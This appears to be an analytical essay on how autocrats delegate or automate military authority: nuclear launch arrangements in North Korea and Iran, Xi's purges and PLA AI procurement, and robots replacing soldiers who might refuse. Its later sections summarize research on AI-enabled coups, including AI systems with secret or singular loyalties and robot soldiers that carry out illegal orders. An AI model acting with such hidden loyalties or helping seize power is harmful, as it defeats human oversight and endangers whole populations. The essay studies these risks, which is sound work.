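If only one person can order a launch, an enemy may hope to disarm the country by killing that person. South Korea's military plans openly include strikes on North Korea's leaders. North Korea's nuclear law of September 2022 gives Kim "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons. If an attack endangers the command system, however, the law requires that "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", according to a plan decided in advance.

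38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) compares this with other ways to keep the weapons usable without Kim. He could name a political successor, but the heir might become a rival while Kim was alive, or decide after his death that retaliation was suicidal. He could give generals conditional authority to fire, but he has replaced senior officers far more often than his father and grandfather did, which suggests he doesn't trust them much. A compromise would give this authority only to a few elite units with short-range weapons and keep the missiles that can reach the United States under Kim's strict control.

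The arrangement in the law suits a distrustful ruler better because it would give nobody else the right to decide. Kim would prepare the order himself, probably with launch sites and targets already chosen, and commanders would carry it out if he were gone. 38 North infers that North Korea would guard against misuse by storing warheads and missiles apart, under separate chains of command, and joining them in a crisis. But a fixed order can't take account of how a war has developed, and Kim might fire early if he doubted that the order would get through.

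Under Article 89 of North Korea's revised constitution, Kim commands the nuclear forces and may now delegate authority to use them to "the state nuclear command organization". The assembly amended the constitution on 23 March 2026, and the government published it online that November (Cole, 2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*).

Analysts disagree over how much has changed. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) notes that North Korea had never mentioned delegation before, and suggests that mobile launchers hiding in remote areas might lose contact with the centre. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) calls it highly probable that the article only makes existing war plans public. On either reading, the wording leaves the choice to Kim, who could delegate in a crisis without granting general standing authority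 in peacetime.

The historian Andrei Lankov, quoted in The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed*, calls the killing of Iran's leaders "the wake-up call". The killings can't explain the provision for an automatic strike, which predates them by more than three years. They could explain the new article, since the assembly met 23 days after Iran's supreme leader died. But the published text probably combines amendments from several sessions since 2021, so the article may have been adopted before his death.

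As North Korea's arsenal grows, Kim will find it harder to control personally. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, estimates that the country had roughly 60 to 100 weapons in July 2026 and was producing enough material for another 7 to 18 each year. At that rate, it would add 35 to 90 weapons in five years, and Kim would need trusted crews and guards for them.

### Iranian launches after Khamenei's death

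Iran gave its missiles to a loyal force, the Revolutionary Guards, and then let that force delegate authority over them. The country's revolutionary leaders thought the regular army might side with the people in an uprising, according to Lawfare, and the Guards now have the most important weapons. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, personally chose the head of the Guards' missile and drone arm. When Israel killed that officer in June 2025, Khamenei appointed Majid Mousavi the next day, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, June 14, 2025, Morning Edition* (2025).

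The Guards developed decentralized command after watching Iraqi forces collapse in 2003, Kasra Aarabi, who studies them at the policy organization United Against Nuclear Iran, told Reuters. Small Wars Journal's *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (2026) describes how they reorganized into 31 commands whose units could fight without orders from above. By the 2026 war, each commander had named successors across three ranks, according to the deputy defence minister, Reza Talaeinik.

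On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei and the Guards' commander. Iran fired about 170 ballistic missiles at Israel that day, according to Kasapoğlu's *The Next 72 Hours in Iran*. Killing the ruler did not disable the missile force, which kept firing for weeks, although its rate of fire fell steeply.

Iranian officials said some units were acting on their own. Foreign minister Abbas Araghchi told Al Jazeera on 1 March that these units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were following general instructions given in advance. Asked about an attack on Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States, he said it "was not our choice", according to Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026).

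Araghchi had a diplomatic reason to disown the attack on Oman. Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* casts doubt on similar remarks by Iran's president, arguing that the 137 missiles and 209 drones Iran fired at the United Arab Emirates on the first day were too large and coordinated a salvo for disorganized units. But officers could have coordinated that salvo before the war and carried it out without new orders. The attack on Oman is harder to explain as part of a sensible plan, so it is better evidence that delegation led to strikes the government didn't want.

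Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research organization, said in the Financial Times' *Military briefing* (2026) that local commanders knew what to do without orders but still needed some kind of command network. He suggested that missile crews might be using field telephones or messengers, which are harder to intercept than radios.

In the twelve-day war of June 2025, Israel also killed senior commanders at the start, and Iranian salvos became less coordinated as the fighting went on. Small Wars Journal attributes Iran's better performance in 2026 partly to wider use of delegation. But Iran also had more warning in 2026 because it could see American forces gathering. The number of launches is a poor measure of how well command worked in either war, since Israel was also destroying launchers. Israeli sources said they had knocked out about half of the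 launchers within 36 hours in 2026.

Khamenei's death is also an imperfect test of what would happen to a regime like Kim's. Kasapoğlu argues that Khamenei stopped taking part in routine command during the 2025 war, when he was confined to bunkers. The Guards were used to working without him. A force that had always waited for one man's order might have reacted very differently.

Authority to fire also does not guarantee that crews will use it. In March, the Israeli military said that some Iranian missile soldiers had refused to go to launch sites for fear of air strikes, though Israel had an interest in saying so (Institute for the Study of War, *Iran Update Special Report, March 24, 2026*, 2026). Kasapoglu's *Between Attrition and Adaptation*, written after fighting flared up again in August, finds heavy losses but no significant defections.

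Delegation kept the regime fighting but weakened the office of supreme leader. Reuters' *Iran's Guards Seize Wartime Power, Blunting Supreme Leader's Role* (2026) reported in April that Iran no longer had a single, undisputed clerical arbiter. Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, has since tried to rebuild the chain of command, and made six military appointments within 48 hours, according to Sharifi's *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War*. The Guards gained this power without a coup because they already had the weapons and the authority to use them when the elder Khamenei died.

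### Would automated launch help?

A machine that retaliated by itself would seem to spare the ruler this choice, because he could make his weapons survive him without trusting an heir or a general. Suppose an enemy thinks a surprise strike has a 60 percent chance of killing the ruler, who would certainly retaliate if he survived:

| Who can fire after the ruler's death | Chance of retaliation |
|---|---|
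| Nobody | 40% |
| Officers, half of whom would fire | 70% |
| Officers, 90 percent of whom would fire | 94% |
| A machine that works 99 percent of the time | 99% |

In this invented example, automation adds only 5 percentage points for a ruler with reliable officers, but 29 for one who expects half of them to hold back. Rulers who trust their officers least would therefore gain the most from automation.

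The Soviet Perimeter system, the nearest historical example, still relied on people. It monitored for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer on duty. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) use Perimeter to argue that fear of a strike on the leadership could tempt other states to automate. North Korea's "automatic" strike also seems to need people, since the law that provides for it also sets up a command organization, whose members Kim appoints, to assist him from decision to execution.

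Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more effective. They asked more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. Some read that a computer would launch the weapons automatically, and others read that humans would decide. Automation made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat. It made the politicians nine points more likely to support backing down, although on average they did not find the threat more believable. The threat in the experiment was meant to stop NATO from opposing an invasion, so the results are only indirect evidence about deterring an attack on a ruler.

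An automated launch system would not deter anyone if it were kept secret, and a ruler could falsely claim to have one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that such a claim might be more credible from an autocrat known to distrust his military. But they also point out that leaders rarely like to give up personal control over important decisions, and a distrustful ruler may be especially unwilling to leave a launch decision to software that somebody else wrote.

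The risk of a launch that nobody ordered would remain. During the Cold War, early-warning systems several times reported attacks that were not happening, and people caught the errors. If each crisis had a 10 percent chance of a communications blackout, and the system misclassified one blackout in 20 as an attack, the risk of an accidental launch would be 0.5 percent per crisis and about 5 percent over ten crises. Hackers could increase that risk. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that machine learning might be more dangerous than fixed rules, because operators may not understand how the system reaches its conclusions.

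Designers could reduce false alarms by requiring evidence of nuclear explosions as well as silence from the leader. But the strikes that killed Khamenei were conventional, and a machine with that rule would not have responded to them. A machine that treated silence alone as an attack might have fired in August 1991, when Soviet plotters cut Gorbachev off. Requiring both silence and conventional bombing would avoid these two problems, but the machine could still treat a coup as a foreign attack if the plotters bombed the palace.

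## China's purges and its turn to military AI

The removals in China's Rocket Force were part of a much larger purge. Xi Jinping has removed most of the high command while the People's Liberation Army (PLA) tries out AI for almost every kind of military task. China is therefore the main current test of the substitution thesis, the claim that a leader who distrusts officers will use AI to make up for them. The purge and the spending on AI could still have separate causes. The kind of distrust also matters, because a ruler could turn to AI either because he doubts his officers' loyalty and fears a coup or because he doubts their skill and fears losing a war.

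### An almost empty commission

The Central Military Commission commands China's armed forces. Since 2017 it has had seats for Xi as chairman, two vice chairmen and four other members. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced that it was investigating Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, who headed the department that plans joint operations. Both had combat experience, which is rare in an army that last fought a full-scale war in 1979. Xi had already removed three other members, so the investigations left only him and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

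In February, Lin and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals whom China had officially purged since 2022, and another 65 who had missed meetings they should have attended. Some of the missing may have been ill, so the total of 101 is an estimate. Of the 35 officers Xi had promoted to the highest rank since 2020, 29 were among the 101. Only 11 of 52 key posts had a permanent holder, and acting officers filled 23 more. In CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*, Taylor Fravel calculates that the purge had affected about 52 percent of the PLA's 176 most senior positions.

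Since August China has moved from investigating the two generals to punishing them. It removed both men from the state's military commission on 28 August, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). On 21 September the Communist Party's leaders approved their expulsion from the party and the military. The party's Central Committee met in late October and confirmed 33 expulsions, according to Prokerala's *Empty seats at China's plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026). It also raised Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, one of the party's top bodies. But Xi and Zhang are still the commission's only members, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

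Two months before that meeting, Lim (2026) pointed out in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that Xi could refill the commission at a single session of the Central Committee. Lim inferred from the delay that Xi found the vacancies acceptable. Xi left the seats empty at the October session, which strengthens that inference. But he may just be waiting for the party congress due in the second half of 2027, when the leadership would normally change.

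Xi has begun to rebuild the ranks below the commission. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that newly promoted full generals had taken over key commands, although acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to hold many other senior posts. In November, observers used insignia and seating at the October meeting to identify new heads of the theatre commands, which run operations in each region, according to The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026). Xi seems willing to appoint field commanders sooner than new members of the commission.

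The purge has probably made large operations harder. In 2024 the PLA twice began big exercises around Taiwan within four days of something that had angered Beijing. In April 2025, after several leaders of the Eastern Theater Command had disappeared, it took 19 days to respond, and the command announced the exercise's name only on the second day. That December, a week after Xi appointed a new commander there, the PLA held a better organized exercise. Exercises with Russia fell from 14 in 2024 to six in 2025. Politics may explain some of these changes. But routine activity in most areas continued or increased, and the evidence overall fits the idea that acting officers can keep an army running more easily than they can plan a complicated operation.

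### Corruption, disloyalty or poor performance

The official accusations support several explanations. The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) reports that the leadership also accused Zhang Youxia and Liu of forming cliques and neglecting their duties. In January, the military's newspaper, PLA Daily, had said they "seriously trampled on and undermined" Xi's authority as the commission's chairman. The New Indian Express' *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece* (2026) reports that in September the newspaper presented the expulsions as the removal of a political danger. These published accusations do not include plotting a coup, and they are poor evidence of Xi's motives because the party wrote them to justify a decision it had already made.

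Corruption is the most common charge. Thomas Christensen, another contributor to the CSIS collection, calls it a red herring in Zhang Youxia's case. The whole PLA has long been corrupt, and anyone near the top has paid bribes, taken them or tolerated them. If Christensen is right, Xi could remove almost any general for corruption, so the charge doesn't explain why he chose Zhang.

In *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, Wuthnow examines 43 officers whom the Pentagon listed as purged between 2023 and December 2025. Of the 15 officers purged up to June 2024, 13 had links to the Rocket Force or the department that buys equipment. Xi then gave a speech demanding a broader campaign, and 21 of the next 25 came from other parts of the military. Wuthnow concludes that investigators started with corruption in the missile programme and widened their search to get the PLA ready for war by 2027,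 a target Xi had set.

Wuthnow notes that 16 of those 25 were operational commanders, who are responsible for having forces ready to fight. They are also best placed to stage a coup, so the figure is equally consistent with a ruler's fear of one. Where they served is more informative, because a ruler worried about a coup should be most suspicious of commanders near the capital. Lin and colleagues found that operational officers made up only a quarter of the leaders purged from the Central Theater Command, which covers Beijing, but more than 85 percent in the Southern Theater Command. This counts somewhat against fear of a coup as the main motive. However, the numbers in each command are small, and the database leaves out officers below lieutenant general, some of whom command the troops a plotter would need.

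Factional rivalry is another possible explanation for the purges. Eighteen of the 43 officers had served with He Weidong, a vice chairman removed in 2025, or in the same region as him at the same time. Judging whether that is a lot would require the same figure for generals who kept their posts. Wuthnow points out that He's political commissar from the Eastern Theater Command was not among the purged, which would be odd if Xi had been breaking up a clique there.

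Wuthnow thinks Xi's wish to consolidate power best explains the fall of Zhang Youxia. Once He Weidong was gone, Zhang was the commission's most powerful general. He was also the son of a revolutionary hero and had long ties to Xi. Wuthnow compares Xi, who kept the discipline chief, with Stalin, who spared Kliment Voroshilov, a political officer who had helped purge the Red Army.

Some analysts suggest instead that Zhang and Liu argued with Xi over the pace of modernization, because they thought the PLA could not learn to fight jointly on a political timetable. Christensen observes that this explanation overlaps with disloyalty, since Xi could take too little progress towards his goals as a sign that Zhang wasn't loyal. John Culver, also writing for CSIS, emphasizes political obedience at home. In 1989 senior officers initially resisted orders to use force against the protesters in Tiananmen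 Square, and Xi may want to make sure this won't happen again.

On the present evidence, poor performance and corruption explain the purge as a whole better than political distrust does, though distrust better explains its last and most dramatic step. This matters for the substitution thesis because Xi may plan to replace bad officers with better ones instead of with machines. Brian Hart, a contributor to the CSIS collection, thinks Xi could turn to younger officers with more experience of AI. But Fravel notes that an officer usually has to serve three to five years in one grade before moving up, and that the purge has cut the pool of candidates for the top commands by more than a third. For several years, Xi may therefore find software easier to get than experienced generals.

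### What the procurement requests show

The best public evidence of what the PLA wants from AI comes from *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It draws on more than 9,000 requests for AI-related goods and services that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul used keywords and a language model to find the requests, had the model translate them, and read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese originals.

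Many of the requests are for software to help commanders make decisions. The PLA asked for tools to forecast political unrest from news and social media, to match intelligence from several sources to a target's location, and to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Other requests concern sensors, a notable number of them for finding ships and submarines. Several are for ways to track satellites. Probasco and colleagues see this as a consistent effort to counter American strengths at sea and in space.

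The evidence excludes classified projects, and the requests do not show whether anyone delivered a working system. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. Probasco and colleagues chose not to count the requests by purpose because many were vague or served several purposes. Readers cannot check individual documents because they are no longer online and the study does not cite them.

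The requests do not by themselves establish the claim about distrust. The study's summary says the PLA views decision-support systems as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. Its list of findings says only that the PLA "may be particularly interested" in such systems for this reason, and supports this with an endnote rather than a quoted request. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), written by the same three researchers for Foreign Affairs, makes the stronger claim that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command, but it predicts only that the PLA "may" use AI as an alternative to its officers.

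The researchers attribute this distrust mostly to doubts about the officers' skill. They describe the officers as weak and inexperienced, and leaders as worried that the chain of command could not keep up with a fast-moving war. A government could have these worries even about officers it considered loyal. The procurement study therefore gives much more support to a version of the substitution thesis in which software makes up for poor judgement than to one in which it protects the ruler from a coup.

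A few requests come closer to regime security. One was for a system to score "personnel" and give early warning about them, based on how many dangerous websites they had registered on and how serious the dangers were. Another was for a tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people, and a third was for a way to search payment data from the apps WeChat and Alipay for signs of gambling. Probasco and colleagues say these could be for watching the PLA's own staff, but can't tell whether the targets were soldiers, civilians or others. Even if they were soldiers, the search for gambling could still be routine counterintelligence, because foreign spies can exploit gambling debts. The requests' method resembles Turkey's scoring of naval officers, but the warning signs have little to do with political loyalty.

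### PLA Daily on the human commander

Lim tested the substitution thesis against articles in PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission. The study selected about 57,000 articles that dealt with AI, command or party control from more than 145,000 published between January 2018 and June 2026. A program then searched their full text for combinations of Chinese keywords and nearby phrases. It counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if the article explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander, typically with phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop".

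The number of such articles rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI also became much more common, rising from 967 to 2,513. If the newspaper had affirmed the commander's authority in the same share of its AI articles as in 2018, it would have done so about 117 times in 2025. Roughly two thirds of the increase therefore reflects the growth in writing about AI, and one third a greater readiness to add the reassurance:

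| | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles mentioning AI | 967 | 2,513 |
| Articles affirming the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 |
| Affirming articles per 100 that mention AI | 4.7 | 6.1 |

Lim found almost no support in the newspaper for replacing commanders with AI. The usual argument is that only humans can bear the risks and responsibility of war. Writers made the case in military terms, such as the needs of the battlefield, more than 20 times as often as they referred to party control.

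Lim also looked for signs that the PLA recognizes the danger of feeding AI false reports. About 340 articles connected AI with training data or data quality, rising from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. References to fabricated data rose from six in all of 2025 to 24 in the first half of 2026. But no article said that purges give officers a reason to misreport and so corrupt the data on which military AI depends. Lim tried several combinations of search terms, and the articles they turned up were about civilian statistical fraud, enemy tampering or technical faults.

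China's leaders know that units misreport. Lim points to disciplinary rules from late 2025 that warn units against faking their readiness for war or inventing training results. Lim argues that these false reports will end up in decision-support software that uses readiness, logistics and personnel records. But much of what the PLA requested in 2023 and 2024 was for sensing, so its submarine tracking could improve even while its information about its own brigades gets worse.

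Lim cautions that PLA Daily prints nothing without authorization, so it shows what the institution is willing to endorse, not what officers privately believe. Keyword counts measure how often writers use certain language and can't replace a close reading of each article. Military language can also serve a political purpose, since defending the commander's role protects officers from interference by politicians as well as by algorithms. Editors may have left out any link between purges and bad data because they cannot print something that would blame Xi's own campaign. Lim argues that this would still be a serious weakness, because it would keep the PLA from debating the problem in its newspaper.

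Lim may still read too much into the newspaper's defence of commanders. Lim suggests that if AI is replacing weakened commanders, someone is imposing the change on an institution that has publicly rejected it. But Xi chairs the commission that owns the newspaper, so its line is presumably acceptable to him. A ruler who intended to replace his officers with software would have little reason to announce this in the newspaper they read. The newspaper would probably defend commanders whether or not AI were replacing them, so its defence is weak evidence either way. The defence is also compatible with centralized command, because Xi is a human commander and the requirement that a person make the final decision does not specify how many people should have that right.

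### An AI commander in the laboratory

In June 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at the Joint Operations College of the PLA's National Defence University had built a "virtual commander." It was used only in computer war games involving all the services, where it made the decisions that would normally fall to the highest-ranking human. The researchers gave it a commander's experience and temperament, which they could adjust, and limited its memory so that it would forget things as people do.

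The system had no authority over real troops, and its builders confined it to the laboratory. They built it because large simulations need someone to play the supreme commander, and senior officers do not have time to do so repeatedly. The experiment is evidence that the PLA will use AI in place of unavailable generals for research and planning, but it is weak evidence about whether Xi would let software command in a war. The report also appeared a year and a half before the investigation of Zhang Youxia.

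A ruler might still find such a system useful. If it could test a general's plan thousands of times, Xi could use the results to challenge advice he distrusted without learning to plan a campaign himself. But someone has to write the rules of the simulated war, including how well Chinese units fight, and officers would supply much of that information. AI has improved greatly since 2024, and a current system could probably command the simulated forces far better, but it would not by itself correct false assumptions about them.

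### Regime security or military competition

Lim presents the purges and the turn to AI as two results of one problem, Xi's need to control an army whose competence he does not fully trust. The timing only partly supports this view. A 2017 government plan called for AI to support military command, and PLA Daily published hundreds of articles about AI in 2018. The current purge began in 2023, so it cannot have started the programme. But Xi also purged officers between 2012 and 2015, so a more general distrust of officers could explain both the purges and the turn to AI.

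Ordinary military competition explains more of what the PLA is trying to buy. Technology for finding American submarines, for example, would not protect Xi from his generals. Many Chinese projects also closely resemble American ones, according to the Foreign Affairs article, including large numbers of cheap drones and a network connecting the sensors and weapons of different services. The United States pursues these without fearing a coup, and China would have strong reasons to do the same even if Xi trusted all his officers.

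The PLA's lack of experience probably gives it an additional reason to want decision-support software. The software substitutes for experience that officers lack, but a worried defence planner would want it as much as a worried dictator would. Regime security better explains the empty seats on the commission, and perhaps some of the monitoring tools. It may also influence how China uses systems bought for other reasons. For example, a network that gives every commander a shared picture of the battlefield could also let Xi's staff follow each commander's movements.

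Evidence about how the PLA sets up its systems would help to separate the two motives:

| What to look for | If regime security is the main motive | If military competition is the main motive |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the combined battlefield picture | Xi's staff, while each command sees only its own part | Commanders in the field as well |
| Who can approve a strike or troop movement | Beijing, even when communications are poor | Lower commanders, within set limits |
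| Who receives records of officers' decisions | Discipline inspectors | Training and planning staff |
| Which units get new systems first | Those near Beijing or under suspicion | Those facing Taiwan and the US Navy |

No single piece of evidence would settle whether fear of a coup shapes how the PLA uses AI. Beijing might insist on approving strikes near Taiwan because it feared an accidental war with the United States, and every army keeps some record of its officers' decisions. The rules on who can approve troop movements inside China, far from any enemy, would be stronger evidence. If the PLA used AI to tighten control over those movements while giving commanders more freedom at sea, fear of a coup would be the more likely reason.

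Another test would be to compare procurement requests from commands that the purge hit hard, such as the Southern Theater Command, with those from the air force, which lost fewer leaders. If distrust drives the spending, requests for decision support should have risen faster in the hard-hit commands after 2024. But acting commanders who hope to keep their posts might also buy AI because Xi is known to favour it, so researchers would need to examine what the systems do as well as how many are requested.

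Xi's choices at the 2027 party congress may be easier to observe. If he fills the commission with experienced commanders and lets them run operations, he will probably be using AI to assist them. The substitution thesis would look stronger if he left the seats empty or gave them to discipline inspectors while his personal staff acquired systems for directing the theatre commands.

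## Replacing soldiers who might refuse

Xi Jinping can leave seats on the Central Military Commission empty, but he can't rule China without soldiers who follow his orders. All rulers depend on such soldiers, any of whom may one day refuse. Several scholars have argued that armed machines could end this dependence. Their argument is broader than the substitution thesis because it covers ordinary soldiers and police as well as the officers a ruler distrusts.

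### The argument from refusal

The argument has four steps:

1. A ruler stays in power only while enough people, above all armed people, carry out orders.
2. These people can refuse, so the ruler has to keep them satisfied.
3. Machines can do much of their work, and engineers can build machines that don't refuse.
4. A ruler with such machines therefore has fewer people to satisfy.

Roff (2016), writing for the blog Duck of Minerva, uses a theory of political survival by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In this theory, a leader depends on a "winning coalition", the group whose support is enough to stay in office, and rewards its members with money, posts and other benefits. Roff argues that a leader who could cheaply and reliably oppress these people would no longer have to reward them. Autonomous weapons could make this possible if they were connected to systems that recognize faces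 and track people's movements and internet use. The weapons would not need to be paid, and fear of them could keep even coalition members loyal. Roff therefore expects dictatorships to want such weapons mainly for use at home, and to buy them, perhaps on the black market, if they can't build them.

Even partial automation could help a dictator. Suppose he keeps 100,000 soldiers and police loyal by paying each of them $10,000 a year more than they could earn elsewhere, at a total cost of $1 billion a year. If machines let 25,000 people do the same work, he could save $750 million a year, minus the cost of the machines. Or he could spend the same $1 billion on the remaining 25,000, raising each bonus to $40,000 and making them much harder for a plotter to win over.

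Michael Horowitz warns in *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (2016), as summarized by CNAS, that a focus on rich democracies such as the United States may miss important trends in military AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he argues that nearly all kinds of government have reasons to adopt it. Democracies can use it to reduce the risk to their soldiers. Autocracies find it "inherently attractive" to rely less on humans in war because they do not trust their people.

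*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) identifies two ways security forces restrain a government. They can overthrow it, or let others do so, if it does too much harm to them or to the part of the population they come from. They can also refuse particular orders, either as an organization or individually. Automation would weaken both restraints. The paper adds that AI systems, if someone successfully controls them, don't build power bases of their own, take bribes or defy authority out of conviction.

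A ruler doesn't have to plan any of this. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to automate because states compete with one another and want cheaper administration. They compare automated states to those that live on oil revenue instead of taxes, which depend less on their citizens and can ignore them with less risk. But oil states still spend money to keep their elites and armies loyal, so the comparison is better evidence that rulers would need a smaller coalition than that they would need none.

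### Singular loyalty

The third step of the argument depends on whom the machines obey. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns about AI systems with singular loyalties, which their designers openly make obey one person or a small group. A secret loyalty, by contrast, is hidden from the system's apparent master. A leader has to earn and maintain human soldiers' allegiance, but an AI workforce might stay loyal whatever the leader did.

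Robot soldiers could become loyal to a single leader without a conspiracy. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a country rushes to buy robot soldiers because war seems close. The head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that the robots obey presidential orders. The designers train them to follow both the law and the president but never settle which comes first, so the robots will carry out illegal orders in some situations. Davidson and colleagues expect public scrutiny to create some pressure for law-abiding machines. A dictator would face less of that pressure and could order engineers to put the ruler's commands first.

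A ruler might not need to automate the whole army. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could stop other forces from intervening. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests that a plotter could succeed with a loyal tenth of the military's AI systems if the other nine tenths did nothing in a crisis. The same reasoning applies to defending a ruler. Human presidential guards fight partly because they fear being disbanded. A robot guard would fight without that fear, so it could be a more dependable counterweight to the army, as long as the ruler or people loyal to the ruler controlled it.

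### Refusal in Beijing, Moscow and Tunis

In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army near Beijing, refused to lead his troops into the city to enforce martial law against the protesters. A military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. Other officers led his army instead, and it was among the units that shot their way through the streets on the night of 3 June. The leadership had also brought in troops from several other parts of the country. Xu's refusal had little effect on the outcome because the leaders could find enough soldiers who would obey.

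In Moscow in August 1991, officers' refusal to act changed the outcome of a coup. The plotters had isolated Mikhail Gorbachev and wanted to take the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Officers of Alpha, an elite KGB unit, expected a bloodbath and did not carry out the assault. Several army commanders also held back, and the coup collapsed on 21 August.

In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* that helps explain why hesitation spreads. Soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so plotters try to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. In Moscow, each unit that held back gave the others another reason to doubt that it had. Obedient machines would have carried out the assault without waiting to see which side was winning, though in this case they would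 have helped the plotters against the country's leader.

Tunisia in January 2011 is the least certain example. According to a popular story, General Rachid Ammar, the head of the army, refused an order from President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali to fire on protesters. Later accounts cast doubt on whether Ben Ali gave such an order. The police shot protesters, but the army did not join in, and Ben Ali fled to Saudi Arabia on 14 January. The army's conduct fits Jack Paine's second kind of disloyalty, in which soldiers let a regime fall without staging a coup. Ben Ali had kept the army small and relied on the police, so he had no other large force to call on when the police could not contain the protests.

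Together these cases support a weaker version of the first two steps. A ruler needs enough armed people to obey and the rest to stay out of the way, but can survive many individual refusals. Famous refusals may also make refusal seem more common than it is, because obedient soldiers attract less attention. Rulers can make refusal less likely by sending troops who have little in common with the protesters, or by recruiting from a community that expects to suffer if the regime falls. Machines would therefore be most useful to a ruler who has too few such troops.

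### How many loyal people a ruler needs

Quinlivan's figures for Syria allow an estimate of how much machines might help. The Alawites, at 12 percent of the population, could supply only 13.7 men aged 20 to 39 per 1,000 inhabitants, short of the 20 per 1,000 used in the conflict in Ulster. Men of that age were 114 of every 1,000 Syrians, so without machines a group would have to be about 17.5 percent of the population (20 ÷ 114) to supply 20 per 1,000.

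Now suppose that machines let one person do the work of four. This multiplier is hypothetical, and there is no good evidence that any security force has achieved it. The group would then need to supply only 5 men per 1,000, so about 4.4 percent of the population would be enough. The result depends heavily on how many eligible men actually serve:

| People whose work one person can do | Share of population needed if all men aged 20–39 serve | If all men aged 20–49 serve | If a third of men aged 20–39 serve |
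|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no machines) | 17.5% | 13.0% | 52.6% |
| 2 | 8.8% | 6.5% | 26.3% |
| 4 | 4.4% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 5.3% |

The last column is the most realistic, because a community also needs men to farm, trade and run the government. If a third of the young men served, a fourfold multiplier would still leave the Alawites slightly short of the required number. Machines no better than this would make minority rule easier, but it would still be difficult.

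A single family would need far more powerful machines to rule on its own. Quinlivan puts the Saudi royal family at about 0.2 percent of the country's population and Saddam Hussein's tribe at about 0.1 percent of Iraq's. Even if every man aged 20 to 39 in these groups served, each Saudi prince would have to do the work of about 70 people, and each of Saddam's tribesmen the work of more than 140. In a generally orderly country, where slightly more than 2 police officers per 1,000 inhabitants may be enough, each Saudi prince would have to do the work of about 7.

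Repression by machines might also provoke more resistance. If it raised the number needed from 20 to 40 per 1,000, the ruler would lose half the benefit of a fourfold multiplier. But counting eligible men can make a regime look stronger than it is, because some will not fight. In December 2024 Bashar al-Asad, Hafez's son, lost Damascus after a rebel offensive of less than two weeks in which much of his army gave up. A ruler in that position would benefit from machines that kept fighting, even if they saved no manpower.

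### What the machines can do in late 2026

The war in Ukraine offers the best public evidence of how far robots can replace soldiers. Machines increasingly hold the front line because Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, according to Livingstone's *‘We don’t have infantry’* (2026). Ukrainian ground robots carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026).

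Farr (2026) reports in *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second* that even in the units that use ground robots most, roughly 19 of every 20 tasks involve supplies or evacuating the wounded rather than fighting. These missions keep soldiers off dangerous roads, but the figures don't show how many soldiers each robot replaces, so they can't be used to calculate the multiplier in the table.

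Armed robots have had mixed results. In November, Axe (2026) reported in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* on an assault that Russian drones defeated. Axe thinks this setback will matter little, because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots and the next attack might get through. In July, the Ukrainian news site ForUA reported in *Україна хоче замінити третину піхоти роботами* that robots could eventually take over up to a third of the infantry's functions at the front. President Zelensky has asked industry for at least 50,000 of them. Even if Ukraine reaches that goal, people will still do most of the infantry's work.

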